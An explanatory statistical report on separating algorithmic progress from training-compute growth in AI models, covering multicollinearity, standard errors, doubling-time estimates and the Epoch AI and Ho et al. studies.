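# Separating algorithmic progress from compute growth when both rise together

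## What is being estimated, and why release date and compute rise together

AI models have improved quickly since about 2010 because developers have trained them with more computation and researchers have found methods that get better results from the same amount. People who study trends in AI try to measure these two contributions separately, usually by fitting a statistical relationship between the performance, training computation and release date of existing models.

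Training compute and developers' know-how have grown together, which makes their effects hard to separate. A model released in 2025 typically used far more compute than one released in 2022, and its developer had three more years of accumulated know-how. The newer model scores higher, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger training run and how much from the know-how. Comparing more models that follow this pattern helps less than one might hope.

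### Compute, algorithms and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. For language models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, so its training compute was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training compute spans many powers of ten across models, so analysts work with its natural logarithm, which rises by 0.69 with each doubling and by 2.30 with each tenfold increase.

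Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given performance. Suppose a company trains a model on a thousand chips for sixty days, and the model answers 70 percent of the questions on an exam correctly. A year later, its engineers train a new model on the same thousand chips with a better method and reach 70 percent in thirty days, using half the compute. Ho and colleagues measure progress the same way, counting one algorithm as twice as good as another if it achieves the same benchmark result with half the compute.

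"Algorithmic progress" is a slightly misleading name, because it also includes gains from better training data. The name has stuck, but Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), prefers "software progress" and suspects that most of the measured gain comes from data. Ho gives the example of gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, which does substantially better than GPT-3 on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with about the same training compute.

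If the engineers in the example used their new recipe for the full sixty days, they would get a model as good as the old recipe would have produced in a hundred and twenty, so their effective compute has doubled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for how efficiently current algorithms use it, and the doubling time is how long better algorithms take to double that factor (a year, in this case). Ho and colleagues estimate that from 2014 to 2023 physical compute grew roughly a millionfold and the algorithmic factor grew about 22,000-fold, which makes effective compute about 22 billion times larger. They call this a naive extrapolation and note that no comparison in their dataset directly shows a 22,000-fold gain.

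### The working model

The usual way to pull the two contributions apart starts from a simple statement. A model's performance equals some baseline, plus an amount that depends on its training compute, plus an amount that depends on how late it came out, plus whatever is left over. In symbols:

performance = a + k × log(compute) + b × (release date) + error

Here k is the compute slope, the gain in performance per unit of log compute with algorithms held fixed. The time slope b is the gain per year with compute held fixed. Nobody observes the quality of a developer's algorithms directly, so the release date, in years, is a proxy for it. The baseline a only sets the zero of the scale.

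The equation uses the logarithm of compute because, when researchers train the same kind of model at many sizes, its error falls as a power of the compute, which makes a straight line once both are in logarithms. These regularities are called scaling laws. A percentage score cannot rise in a straight line past 100, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine 38 benchmarks into one open-ended scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, scores 2.65. They then relate those scores to log compute in a similar equation, but their b is the level of algorithmic quality, while b here is the yearly rise in that level. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also fits a similar equation, with a separate term for each developer and each publication period instead of a single straight line in time. It leaves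 out reasoning models because they use a lot of compute while answering, which its data do not capture.

The annual efficiency gain, the factor by which required compute falls in a year, follows from the equation. Better algorithms add b to performance each year, and each unit of log compute adds k. A developer who wants only to match last year's score can therefore use b/k fewer units of log compute, which reduces the compute required by a factor of exp(b/k). Required compute halves when log compute falls by ln 2, or 0.69, so the doubling time for efficiency is ln 2 × k/b years.

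The annual efficiency gain therefore depends on both coefficients. If algorithms add 0.2 to performance every year, for example, the gain is exp(1), or about 2.7, when k is 0.2, and exp(2), or about 7.4, when k is 0.1. The yearly improvement at fixed compute is the same in both cases, but when k is smaller, extra compute raises performance less, so more of it is needed to match the algorithmic improvement.

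### How fast training compute has grown

The standard figures come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. In May 2024, its researchers Sevilla and Roldán estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. A model counts as notable if it has a highly cited paper, a record result, historical importance or heavy use. The latest figure, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 5, 2026), is a factor of 5 a year for frontier language models since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The table gives these rates along with g, the yearly rise in log compute.

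| Models counted | Period | Growth per year (90% interval) | g | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 1.41 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Ten largest at the time of release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 1.67 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| The same, after a slowdown around 2018 | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 1.44 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
| Ten largest language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3) | 1.61 | Epoch AI, 2024 |
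| Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× (4–6) | 1.61 | Epoch AI, 2026 |

The growth rate of training compute depends on which models one counts. For notable language models of all sizes, compute grew by a factor of 9.5 a year between June 2017 and May 2024, which Sevilla and Roldán attribute to language models starting small and catching up with the rest of the field. For the largest models, the estimates are between 4 and 5 times a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives about 5.

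Epoch AI found that, among the largest models since 2018, the number of chips per training run grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of the run by 1.53 and the speed of the hardware by 1.41. Chip makers supplied the faster hardware, while developers chose to use more chips and train for longer. Those two choices account for nearly three quarters of the growth in training compute in log terms.

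Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. Epoch AI now puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year, and the growth in chip performance per dollar since 2023 at 1.49 times a year. Multiplying these gives growth in training compute of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured rate, although the periods may not match exactly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on all compute, not only training, is growing 4 times a year and OpenAI's 3 times.

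Developers spend the money one generation of models at a time. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. By the estimates that Sevilla and Roldán cite, GPT-4 used 2 × 10^25 in March 2023 and Google's Gemini Ultra used 5 × 10^25 that December. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26. Training compute thus grew by a factor of roughly 1,700 in the five years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or a little over fourfold a year.

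Each of these generations also came with new methods, since a company paying for its largest training run yet will use the best methods it has. Algorithmic advances can also drive compute growth. Ho and colleagues suggest that the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, may have made it easier to use large amounts of compute productively, which would have led to some of the scaling. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes compute and algorithms as "two tightly coupled forces". The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues lists this coupling among its limitations. In summarizing that paper, Epoch AI plots its 231 models by date and size and remarks that it is unclear how far scale or efficiency drove the better results.

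Newer models don't always use more training compute. GPT-5 used less than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training with a smaller model, according to an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Such cases are very useful for separating algorithmic progress from compute growth.

### Two models, two explanations

In an invented example, a second model comes out two years after the first, uses 20 times the compute, and scores 1.1 units higher, which is about the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the scale of Ho and colleagues. The natural log of 20 is 3.00, so compute accounts for 3.00 × k of the gain, where k is the gain per unit of log compute, and algorithms must account for the rest.

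| If k is | Gain from compute | Gain from algorithms | b, per year | Annual efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 22× | 2.7 months |
| 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |

Both rows reproduce the two scores exactly, so we can't use the scores to choose between them. Neither value of k is unreasonable, since Ho and colleagues got values between 0.12 and 0.20 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Yet algorithms account for two thirds of the improvement in the first row and two fifths in the second.

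The last two columns change much more than the first. Going from 0.12 to 0.22 nearly doubles k but cuts the annual efficiency gain by a factor of eight, because k affects it in two ways. A higher k leaves less of the improvement for algorithms to explain, and it also means that a given improvement corresponds to less compute. Both effects follow from the total trend, b + gk, which is the yearly gain from algorithms and compute together. The total is 0.55 a year in every row and g is 1.50, so b/k = 0.55/k − 1.50. The data determine the 0.55 and the 1.50 well enough, so the estimate of b/k depends mainly on k.

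A third model would not settle the question if it came another two years later with another 20 times the compute and another 1.1 units, because both rows would fit it perfectly too. A useful third model would break the pattern. Suppose a developer had released a small model on the same day as the second one, with equally good algorithms but only as much compute as the first. It should score 0.36 below the second model if k is 0.12, and 0.66 below if k is 0.22, a difference large enough to measure. This is why a model that departs from the trend, like GPT-5, is so informative about k. The amount of off-trend variation in a dataset, meaning the part of log compute that release date does not predict, determines how precisely anyone can estimate the two slopes.

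### Who needs the figures separately

Some questions require only the overall trend. Ho and colleagues extend the frontier's trend, which they also put at 0.55 units a year, to October 2028 without asking what drives it. They add that a slowdown in compute scaling could make the forecast wrong. A forecaster who expects such a slowdown needs to know b, the part of the trend that would continue despite it.

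Compute policy relies on the efficiency gain, exp(b/k). Some proposals for regulating AI apply to any training run above a set number of FLOP. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that such a threshold has to come down as algorithms improve, and that at some point a dangerous model might need so little compute that nobody could monitor the hardware. It cites estimates of the efficiency gain that range from 3 to 60 times a year, and a regulator could hardly write one rule that suits both rates. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, then after three years it would take about 4 × 10^24 at the low rate, still a very large training run, and about 5 × 10^20 at the high rate, several hundred times less than GPT-3 used.

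The third use is estimating how far software alone can carry progress. If AI systems take over AI research, their improvements might speed up further research even with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds an economic model of this loop and takes the rate of efficiency progress from published estimates, which disagree by an order of magnitude. The explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than learning all the other inputs combined. The explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

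## Measuring how much the data can distinguish

If every model used exactly the compute that its release date predicts, even a hundred models would not be enough to determine the compute slope k. Real models deviate from that trend, and simple formulas give a margin of error for k based on the size of those deviations.

An invented dataset of 100 models, released at an even pace over six years, shows how this works. Training compute grows by a factor of 4.1 each year, so g is 1.41, and the true values of k and b are both 0.2. Compute therefore adds 1.41 × 0.2 = 0.282 to performance each year and algorithms add 0.2, for a total trend of 0.482. The true annual efficiency gain is exp(1), or 2.7, so efficiency doubles every 8.3 months. An analyst has to recover these figures from only the models' scores, dates and compute.

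### If compute followed the date exactly

Suppose that every model sits exactly on the compute trend. If t is the release date in years and c is log compute at the start of the period, then log(compute) = c + gt. Putting that into the working equation gives:

performance = a + k(c + gt) + bt + error = (a + kc) + (b + gk)t + error

This is a straight line in time, and its slope is the total trend. The analyst can estimate the slope well, but it depends on k and b only through the sum b + gk. Raising k by 0.05 and lowering b by 0.05 × 1.41, or about 0.07, leaves the slope unchanged, and adjusting the baseline a offsets the change in kc. Every predicted score stays the same, so all the rows below fit the 100 scores equally well.

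| k | b | Total trend | Annual efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.341 | 0.482 | 30× | 2.4 months |
| 0.15 | 0.271 | 0.482 | 6.1× | 4.6 months |
| 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.482 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |
| 0.25 | 0.130 | 0.482 | 1.7× | 16 months |
| 0.30 | 0.059 | 0.482 | 1.2× | 42 months |

If k were 0.342, compute would account for the whole trend and algorithms for none of it.

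Hansen calls this situation strict multicollinearity in the graduate textbook *Econometrics* (2010). Greene illustrates it in the lecture slides for *Econometrics I* with the theory that a painting's price depends on its area, its ratio of width to height, and its height. Greene calls this theory perfectly respectable, but no sales records could separate the three effects, because the area and the ratio determine the height.

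Hansen thinks strict multicollinearity does little harm in practice, because the software can't finish the calculation and the researcher soon finds out why. But some programs drop a variable and continue. Greene reports that Stata did this on a test dataset with nearly collinear variables. With the AI models, this would be worse than an error message, because if the program dropped the release date, the analyst would get k = 0.342 and conclude that algorithms had not improved.

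If compute grew at a perfectly steady rate, progress per year and progress per tenfold increase in compute would also be interchangeable. Gundlach and colleagues use the 4.1-fold yearly growth of compute to convert between the two. They suggest that the measured rate of algorithmic progress may result more from the regularity of compute growth than from the discovery of new methods.

### What off-trend models add

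Real models scatter around the trend. Let u be the off-trend part of log compute, so that log(compute) = c + gt + u. A model with u = 0.69 used twice the compute that its date predicts. The working equation becomes:

performance = (a + kc) + (b + gk)t + ku + error

Now k also appears on its own, multiplying u. To get u, the analyst regresses log compute on release date and keeps the residuals, which by construction have no correlation with the date. Because t and u are uncorrelated, the estimates of their slopes don't interfere with each other, and each slope has the standard error of an ordinary one-variable regression:

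standard error of k = σ / (√n × sd(u))

standard error of the total trend = σ / (√n × sd(t))

Here n is the number of models, σ is the typical size of the error in performance, and sd stands for standard deviation. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, and a range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate covers the true value about 95% of the time. Greene derives the general rule that, for any number of variables, the variance of a coefficient is σ² divided by the sum of squared residuals from regressing its variable on all the others.

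By the Frisch–Waugh theorem, fitting performance to compute and date together gives the same k as fitting performance to u. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the theorem to fit one compute slope to several groups of results at once. They subtract each group's average from log compute and log performance, then fit a line to what is left. Here the analyst subtracts a trend in time instead of a group average.

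In the invented dataset, log compute and release date have a correlation of 0.95, so sd(u) is 0.80. Since exp(0.80) is 2.2, a typical model's compute differs from the amount predicted by its date by a factor of about 2.2. The release dates are spread evenly over six years, which gives them a standard deviation of 1.73 years, and the noise σ is 0.2. The table shows what the formulas give for these values, with the ranges centred on the true values.

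| Quantity | True value | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total trend | 0.482 | 0.012 | 0.459 to 0.505 |
| k | 0.200 | 0.025 | 0.151 to 0.249 |
| b | 0.200 | 0.037 | 0.128 to 0.272 |

The analyst knows the total trend to within 5% but k only to within 24%. The time slope b is known even less precisely, because it equals the total trend minus gk. The error in k accounts for about nine tenths of the variance of b.

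If compute had varied as widely but been uncorrelated with the date, the standard error of k would have been 0.008. The correlation multiplies the variance of the estimate (the square of the standard error) by about 10. This multiplier is the variance inflation factor, and for two variables with correlation ρ it equals 1/(1 − ρ²).

These standard errors assume that each model's error is independent of the others, which makes them too small. Ten models from one developer share much of their data and know-how, so they provide less information than ten models from ten developers. For this reason, Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of language models included at most three models from any one paper, which excluded about 50 models.

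### From the compute slope to the doubling time

Most people want the efficiency gain or the doubling time, not k. Since b equals the total trend minus gk, dividing by k gives:

b/k = (total trend)/k − g

Dividing the total trend by k gives the growth of effective compute, which is the extra log compute that would have produced the same yearly gain in performance. Subtracting g, the growth of physical compute, leaves the part due to algorithms. In the invented dataset, 0.482/0.2 is 2.41, so effective compute grows 11-fold a year. Physical compute grows 4.1-fold, and better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 2.7.

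Whitfill and colleagues apply the same identity to data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They use the logarithm of that horizon as the performance measure, take k from two families of open models, and estimate b/k at 1.265, an efficiency gain of about 3.5 times a year. Their 95% interval runs from 0.667 to 3.614, or from 1.9 to 37 times a year. The interval also reflects uncertainty about the trend in time horizons.

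The identity also implies that, for small errors, the percentage error in b/k is the percentage error in k divided by algorithms' share of the total trend. In the invented dataset, algorithms supply 0.2 of the total trend of 0.482, or 41%, so a 1% error in k becomes a 2.4% error in b/k. If algorithms supplied only a fifth of the trend, a 1% error in k would become a 5% error in b/k. The efficiency gain is the exponential of b/k, which widens the range further.

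| k | b/k | Annual efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.151 (low end of the range) | 1.78 | 5.9× | 4.7 months |
| 0.200 (true value) | 1.00 | 2.7× | 8.3 months |
| 0.249 (high end of the range) | 0.53 | 1.7× | 15.8 months |

This table holds the total trend fixed at 0.482, so its range leaves out the small error in the trend and isn't quite a confidence interval for the doubling time. Even with 100 models and little noise, the doubling time is uncertain by a factor of more than three. The range extends from 3.6 months below the true value to 7.5 months above it.

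Published estimates show the same sensitivity. Ho and colleagues got values of k from the three LLaMA families. A value of 0.20 gives a fourfold efficiency gain per year, 0.18 gives a fivefold gain, and 0.12 gives a twentyfold gain. They recalculate b for each value, and it rises as k falls, just as the identity requires.

### Wide intervals without bias

Econometricians call a strong but imperfect correlation between explanatory variables near multicollinearity. It makes the estimates of k and b imprecise, but not systematically too high or too low. If an analyst redrew the 100 models many times with new errors, the estimates of k would be centered on 0.2. Greene points out that least squares remains unbiased at any correlation short of perfect, and that no other unbiased linear method is more precise.

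The calculated standard errors also grow with the correlation, so an analyst can see that the estimates are imprecise. Hansen concludes that there is "no distortion in inference". Bias needs another cause, such as developers with better algorithms choosing larger training runs. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that near-collinearity can then enlarge that bias.

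The econometrician Arthur Goldberger thought textbooks made far too much of multicollinearity. In an interview reproduced in the blog post *Goldberger Explains Why My Referee Was Wrong*, he says "the terrible thing that happens is you get large standard errors." He adds that small samples have the same effect, but textbooks have no chapter on them because nobody has given the problem a fancy name. Goldberger named it "micronumerosity" and wrote a parody of a textbook chapter about it, which Hansen reprints.

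In Hansen's two-variable example, the variance of a coefficient is σ²/[n(1 − ρ²)], so a high correlation increases the variance just as a small sample does, which is the basis of the joke. With a correlation of 0.95, 1 − ρ² is about 0.1. The 100 invented models therefore provide about as much information about k as 10 models whose compute varied as widely but was uncorrelated with their dates. The blog post draws a practical lesson from a referee who rejected its author's paper because two variables were highly correlated, even though the standard errors were small. If an estimate of k has a narrow interval despite a correlation of 0.95, the correlation alone is no reason to reject it.

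By the same formula, the standard error of k is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models. More data therefore help even if they are "more of the same", contrary to the textbook advice on multicollinearity that Goldberger's parody mocks. But they help slowly. Halving the standard error takes 400 models instead of 100, and at the invented dataset's pace the other 300 would take 18 years to appear. The range for the doubling time would still be 6.2 to 11.3 months. Doubling sd(u) would also halve the standard error, with only the original 100 models, so a few models far off the trend can reduce it more than hundreds near the trend. A model with exactly the compute that its date predicts has u = 0 and adds nothing to the estimate of k, though it does make the estimate of the total trend more precise.

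Dropping one of the two variables removes the correlation problem but introduces what Hansen calls omitted variable bias. If the analyst leaves out release date, the regression attributes to compute the gains from everything that improved alongside it, and the estimate of k comes out near 0.33 instead of 0.20. Its 95% range, 0.31 to 0.35, is narrow and excludes the true value. The identity would then put the efficiency gain at 6% a year, when the true figure is 2.7-fold. Near-collinearity makes dropping a variable tempting because the shorter regression looks much more precise.

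### Why a good fit does not help

Papers usually report R², the share of the variation in performance that the equation accounts for, but a high R² does not show that the data can separate algorithmic progress from compute growth. In the invented dataset, R² is about 0.95 for the full equation, 0.93 for a regression on compute alone, and 0.91 for one on release date alone. The three are close because nearly all the variation in performance comes from the total trend, and either variable can stand in for that trend. Every row of the first table would have the same R², even though the doubling times range from 2.4 months to 42.

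*Enlarging of the sample to address multicollinearity* (2024) notes that a high R² together with wide intervals for the separate coefficients is a classic sign of near-collinearity. In an example from Greene, a regression of gasoline consumption on income and four prices has an R² of 96%, yet none of the four price coefficients is clearly different from zero. The prices matter together, but the data can't separate their individual effects. Likewise, the preferred equation in the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues has an R² of about 0.91 on models held out of the fit, while its 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

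A more informative measure is how much of the variation that remains after removing the time trend comes from compute. In the invented dataset, compute accounts for 39% of this variation and noise for the rest. The estimate of k has to come from that 39%.

### Checking a dataset

Anyone with a list of models can measure how well it distinguishes algorithmic progress from compute growth, and most of the work comes before fitting a doubling time. The checks below are ordered from the crudest to the most specific.

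The first step is to plot log compute against release date. The plot shows where the off-trend models are, whether they cover the whole period or only, say, the last two years, and whether the trend bends, as Epoch AI found for the largest models around 2018. The amount of scatter is hard to judge by eye, though. Compute in the invented dataset grows by a factor of about 4,700 over the six years, so deviations by a factor of 2.2 look like a thin band around a line.

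Regressing log compute on date measures the width of that band. The standard deviation of the residuals, sd(u), is best reported as a factor of compute, because "typically within a factor of 2.2 of the trend" is easier to judge than "0.80". The number of models, the noise and sd(u) together determine the standard error of k. But not all of the measured scatter is useful. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so many values are outside estimates, and errors in them increase sd(u) without adding any information. If the analyst fits a straight line to a trend that bends, the bend also ends up in the residuals, and algorithmic progress may have changed pace at the same time.

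Most statistical software reports the variance inflation factor, which measures how much the correlation increases the variance of a coefficient estimate. Here the increase is a factor of 10, but this measure doesn't account for the noise or the number of models. Greene's slides include a request for help from a researcher whose two variables had a correlation of 0.96 and inflation factors of about 12. With 24,025 observations, both coefficients were still statistically significant. Greene also gives a common cut-off for the condition number, a related measure, which counts as "large" above 30, but asks what that means.

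The variance inflation factor can change even when the precision of k doesn't. Suppose the 100 invented models had come out over twelve years instead of six, with the same scatter around the same trend. The correlation would rise to 0.987 and the factor from 10 to 38. The standard error of k would still be 0.025, because n, σ and sd(u) haven't changed, and the estimate of the total trend would be twice as precise. The factor rises only because it compares the dataset with an imaginary one in which all the growth in compute is unrelated to time.

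After fitting the equation, the analyst can draw the joint confidence region, the set of pairs (k, b) compatible with the data. The region is a long, thin ellipse close to the line b = 0.482 − 1.41k. The errors in the two estimates have a correlation of −0.95, so an analyst who overestimates k almost certainly underestimates b.

Separate intervals for k and b do not show this. A k of 0.249 and a b of 0.272 each lie within their own 95% range, but together they imply a total trend of 0.623, twelve standard errors above the true one. The ellipse also shows why the doubling time is the least precisely estimated. All pairs with the same doubling time lie on a straight line through the origin, and the ellipse cuts across those lines, so a short move along it changes the doubling time a great deal. The ellipse is reliable only if the equation behind it is correct. If selection bias has shifted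 the estimate of k, the ellipse will be in the wrong place but no wider.

The last check is to refit the equation with each model left out in turn, since a few models can strongly affect the estimate. A model's weight in the estimate of k grows with the square of its distance from the compute trend. For example, a model from the middle of the period with 11 times the compute that its date predicts (u = 2.4) supplies 9% of the information about k. If it scores 0.4 above the value predicted from the other 99 models, including it raises k from 0.200 to 0.215 and lengthens the doubling time from 8.3 to 10 months.

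A large shift like that is a reason to look up how the developer trained the model, whether the compute figure is reliable, and whether a stronger model supplied some of the training data. It is not a reason to drop the model, because models far from the trend are the ones that identify k and are therefore the best evidence in the dataset. Dropping one model at a time can also miss a group of models with a shared error. For example, if one developer trained five models on unusually good data, removing one would barely change the estimate because the other four would still affect it in the same way. Dropping all of a developer's models at once, one developer at a time, catches this.

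## Fitting both trends in one regression

The best-known doubling times come from regressions that estimate the effects of compute and release date together, across about a decade of published models. Researchers at Epoch AI and MIT applied this method to image classifiers in 2022 and to language models in 2024. Both studies found that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight or nine months. Their equations refine the working equation, so their precision has the same limits. The language-model study has two versions with different results, which shows how far a correction to the data can move the estimate.

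### Image classifiers

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, studied models that sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard test set, into categories. Their equation for effective compute, on a log scale, is the working equation with the estimates filled in:

effective compute term = constant + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute)

An S-shaped curve turns this term into a number between 0 and 1. The model multiplies that number by a similar one for the training images to predict accuracy. In the fit, k is 0.154 and b is 0.159. The paper puts b/k at 1.01, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 2.15, and describes this as a 101% yearly expansion of effective compute. But compute enters as a logarithm, so a yearly rise of 1.01 multiplies effective compute by 2.7. The mean doubling time is 8.95 months, with an interval from 3.55 to 25.40.

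Using a simpler method, an earlier study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match the performance of AlexNet, a 2012 model, halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the halving time depends on the level of performance chosen. They calculated a halving time of 7.7 months for an accuracy of 60% but 0.67 months for 88%, because early models might need almost unlimited compute to reach the harder target. A regression uses models at every level of performance, but it has to assume an equation that links them.

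### A scaling law with time terms

For language models, Ho and colleagues collected results on three standard sets of text, published between 2012 and 2023, and had enough information to use about 231 models. They measured performance by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. They started from a scaling law in which part of the loss comes from having too few parameters (N) and part from having too little training data (D), and let both parts shrink over time:

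loss = A × N^(−k₁) × exp(−b₁t) + B × D^(−k₂) × exp(−b₂t)

A and B are constants that differ between the three sets of text, and t is the release date in years. In the paper, k₁ and b₁ are α_param and α_year, and k₂ and b₂ are β_data and β_year. The logarithm of the first part is log A − k₁ log N − b₁t, which is the working equation with parameters in place of compute and the signs reversed, because a lower loss is better. The second part has the same form for data, with k₂ and b₂.

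The usual formula, ln 2 × k/b, turns each pair into a doubling time, one for effective parameters and one for effective data. Compute is about 6ND, so the log growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to that of effective compute:

b/k = b₁/k₁ + b₂/k₂

The reciprocals of the doubling times add, so the combined doubling time is 1/(1/T₁ + 1/T₂), where T₁ is the doubling time for parameters and T₂ the one for data. In the preprint, the point estimates are 11.8 years for parameters and 9.2 months for data, which combine to 8.7 months. The paper reports 8.4 months, the median over 100 bootstrap samples. A bootstrap redraws the dataset at random, with some models appearing more than once and others not at all, and refits the equation each time to see how much the answer varies.

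The study cannot establish that nearly all algorithmic progress came from using data better, although these numbers seem to suggest it. In the preprint, neither b₁ nor b₂ is statistically distinguishable from zero, although the combined rate is. The two estimates are negatively correlated across the bootstrap samples. The paper also acknowledges that improved data could produce the same pattern as algorithms that use data better.

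Ho and colleagues also warn that algorithmic improvements and scaling "have historically been introduced concurrently", which can make their contributions hard to separate. The paper's intervals reflect the resulting imprecision but not any selection bias.

### What changed between the two versions

The preprint appeared in March 2024 and the final version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. The phrase "approximately every 8 months" appears in both abstracts, but the estimates behind it differ between the two versions.

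| Doubling time in months | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Across several equations, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

The headline intervals, 4.5 to 14.3 and 3.3 to 11.3, are not directly comparable, because the first is a 95% interval and the second a 90% one. At 95%, the second estimate is less precise, with a longest doubling time about six times the shortest, compared with about three times for the first. The published text labels the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the abstract calls it 90%. The abstract must be right, since a footnote gives a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6, for comparison with the preprint's 95% interval.

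In an appendix to the published version, Ho and colleagues give two reasons for the changes. They reviewed the data again and corrected errors, and they changed how they combine different equations. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of equation and penalty (a term that discourages large coefficients), several of which could share the same equation. The published version uses each equation once, with its best penalty, to better represent the disagreement between equations. The second change affects only the lower half of the table, so the drop from 8.4 to 6.1 months must come mainly from the corrected data. Epoch AI has put the study's code online, but the appendix does not list the corrected entries.

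The coefficients show where the drop occurred.

| Point estimate | Preprint | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| k₁ (parameters) | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| b₁ | 0.004 | −0.001 |
| k₂ (data) | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| b₂ | 0.036 | 0.038 |
| b₁/k₁ + b₂/k₂ | 0.96 | 1.25 |
| Doubling time from these estimates | 8.7 months | 6.6 months |

The time slope for data, b₂, barely changed, but the slope for the amount of data, k₂, fell by a quarter, which alone would have shortened the doubling time from 8.7 to 6.6 months. That fall of 0.010 is no larger than the standard error the study reports for k₂. As in the invented dataset, a small error in the estimated effect of scale changes the doubling time a lot.

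Ho and colleagues tested the preprint's result by accounting for vocabulary size, adding a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and allowing for similarities between models from the same paper. The central estimates stayed between 8.0 and 8.8 months. In the published version, the same three checks gave 4.5 to 5.5 months. Each range is narrow, but the two do not overlap. The checks in each version all used the same data, so their agreement could not show how much the estimate would change with different data.

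The definition of training data matters too. The main estimate uses dataset size, but some developers train on the same text many times, so the paper also tried counting every token seen, with or without diminishing returns from repetition. Where the number of repetitions was unknown, it either dropped the model or assumed a single pass.

| How training data are counted | Preprint, months (95% interval) | Published version, months (95% interval) |
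|---|---|---|
| All tokens seen, unknown cases dropped | 3.5 (1.4 to 20.9) | 3.0 (0.9 to 22.0) |
| All tokens seen, one pass assumed | 9.1 (4.8 to 16.9) | 1.7 (−7.3 to 20.2) |
| Diminishing returns, unknown cases dropped | 5.7 (1.7 to 28.0) | 3.4 (0.9 to 10.9) |
| Diminishing returns, one pass assumed | 9.2 (4.8 to 18.1) | 5.8 (2.4 to 16.4) |

The preprint concluded that its results were robust to this choice, but the published version calls the estimates "highly noisy". The published version also gives good reason to distrust the second row, because some papers report 100 to 1,000 passes over the same text, and repeated passes can't be as useful as new text.

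### What later estimates found

Both regressions are now mainly of historical interest. The language-model data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post revised in February 2026, lists two later estimates alongside the 8-month doubling time. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, or doubling every 6 months. *Price of Progress* (Gundlach and others, 2025) used the falling prices of open models to estimate a threefold gain a year, or a doubling every 7½ months.

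These figures do little to confirm one another, because Amodei's is a guess and the others are uncertain. The 2025 regression on combined benchmarks gave a range of fourfold to twentyfold for yearly gains, and Whitfill and colleagues' interval ran from 1.9-fold to 37-fold. The 8-month figure is compatible with most of this range, but so are much faster rates.

### Why a doubling time can have a negative interval

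The doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2, or about 8.3, divided by b/k. This conversion causes little trouble when b/k is well above zero. As b/k approaches zero from above, the doubling time grows without limit, and just below zero it is a very large negative number. Rates of 0.01 and −0.01 are almost the same, but they give doubling times of 832 and −832 months.

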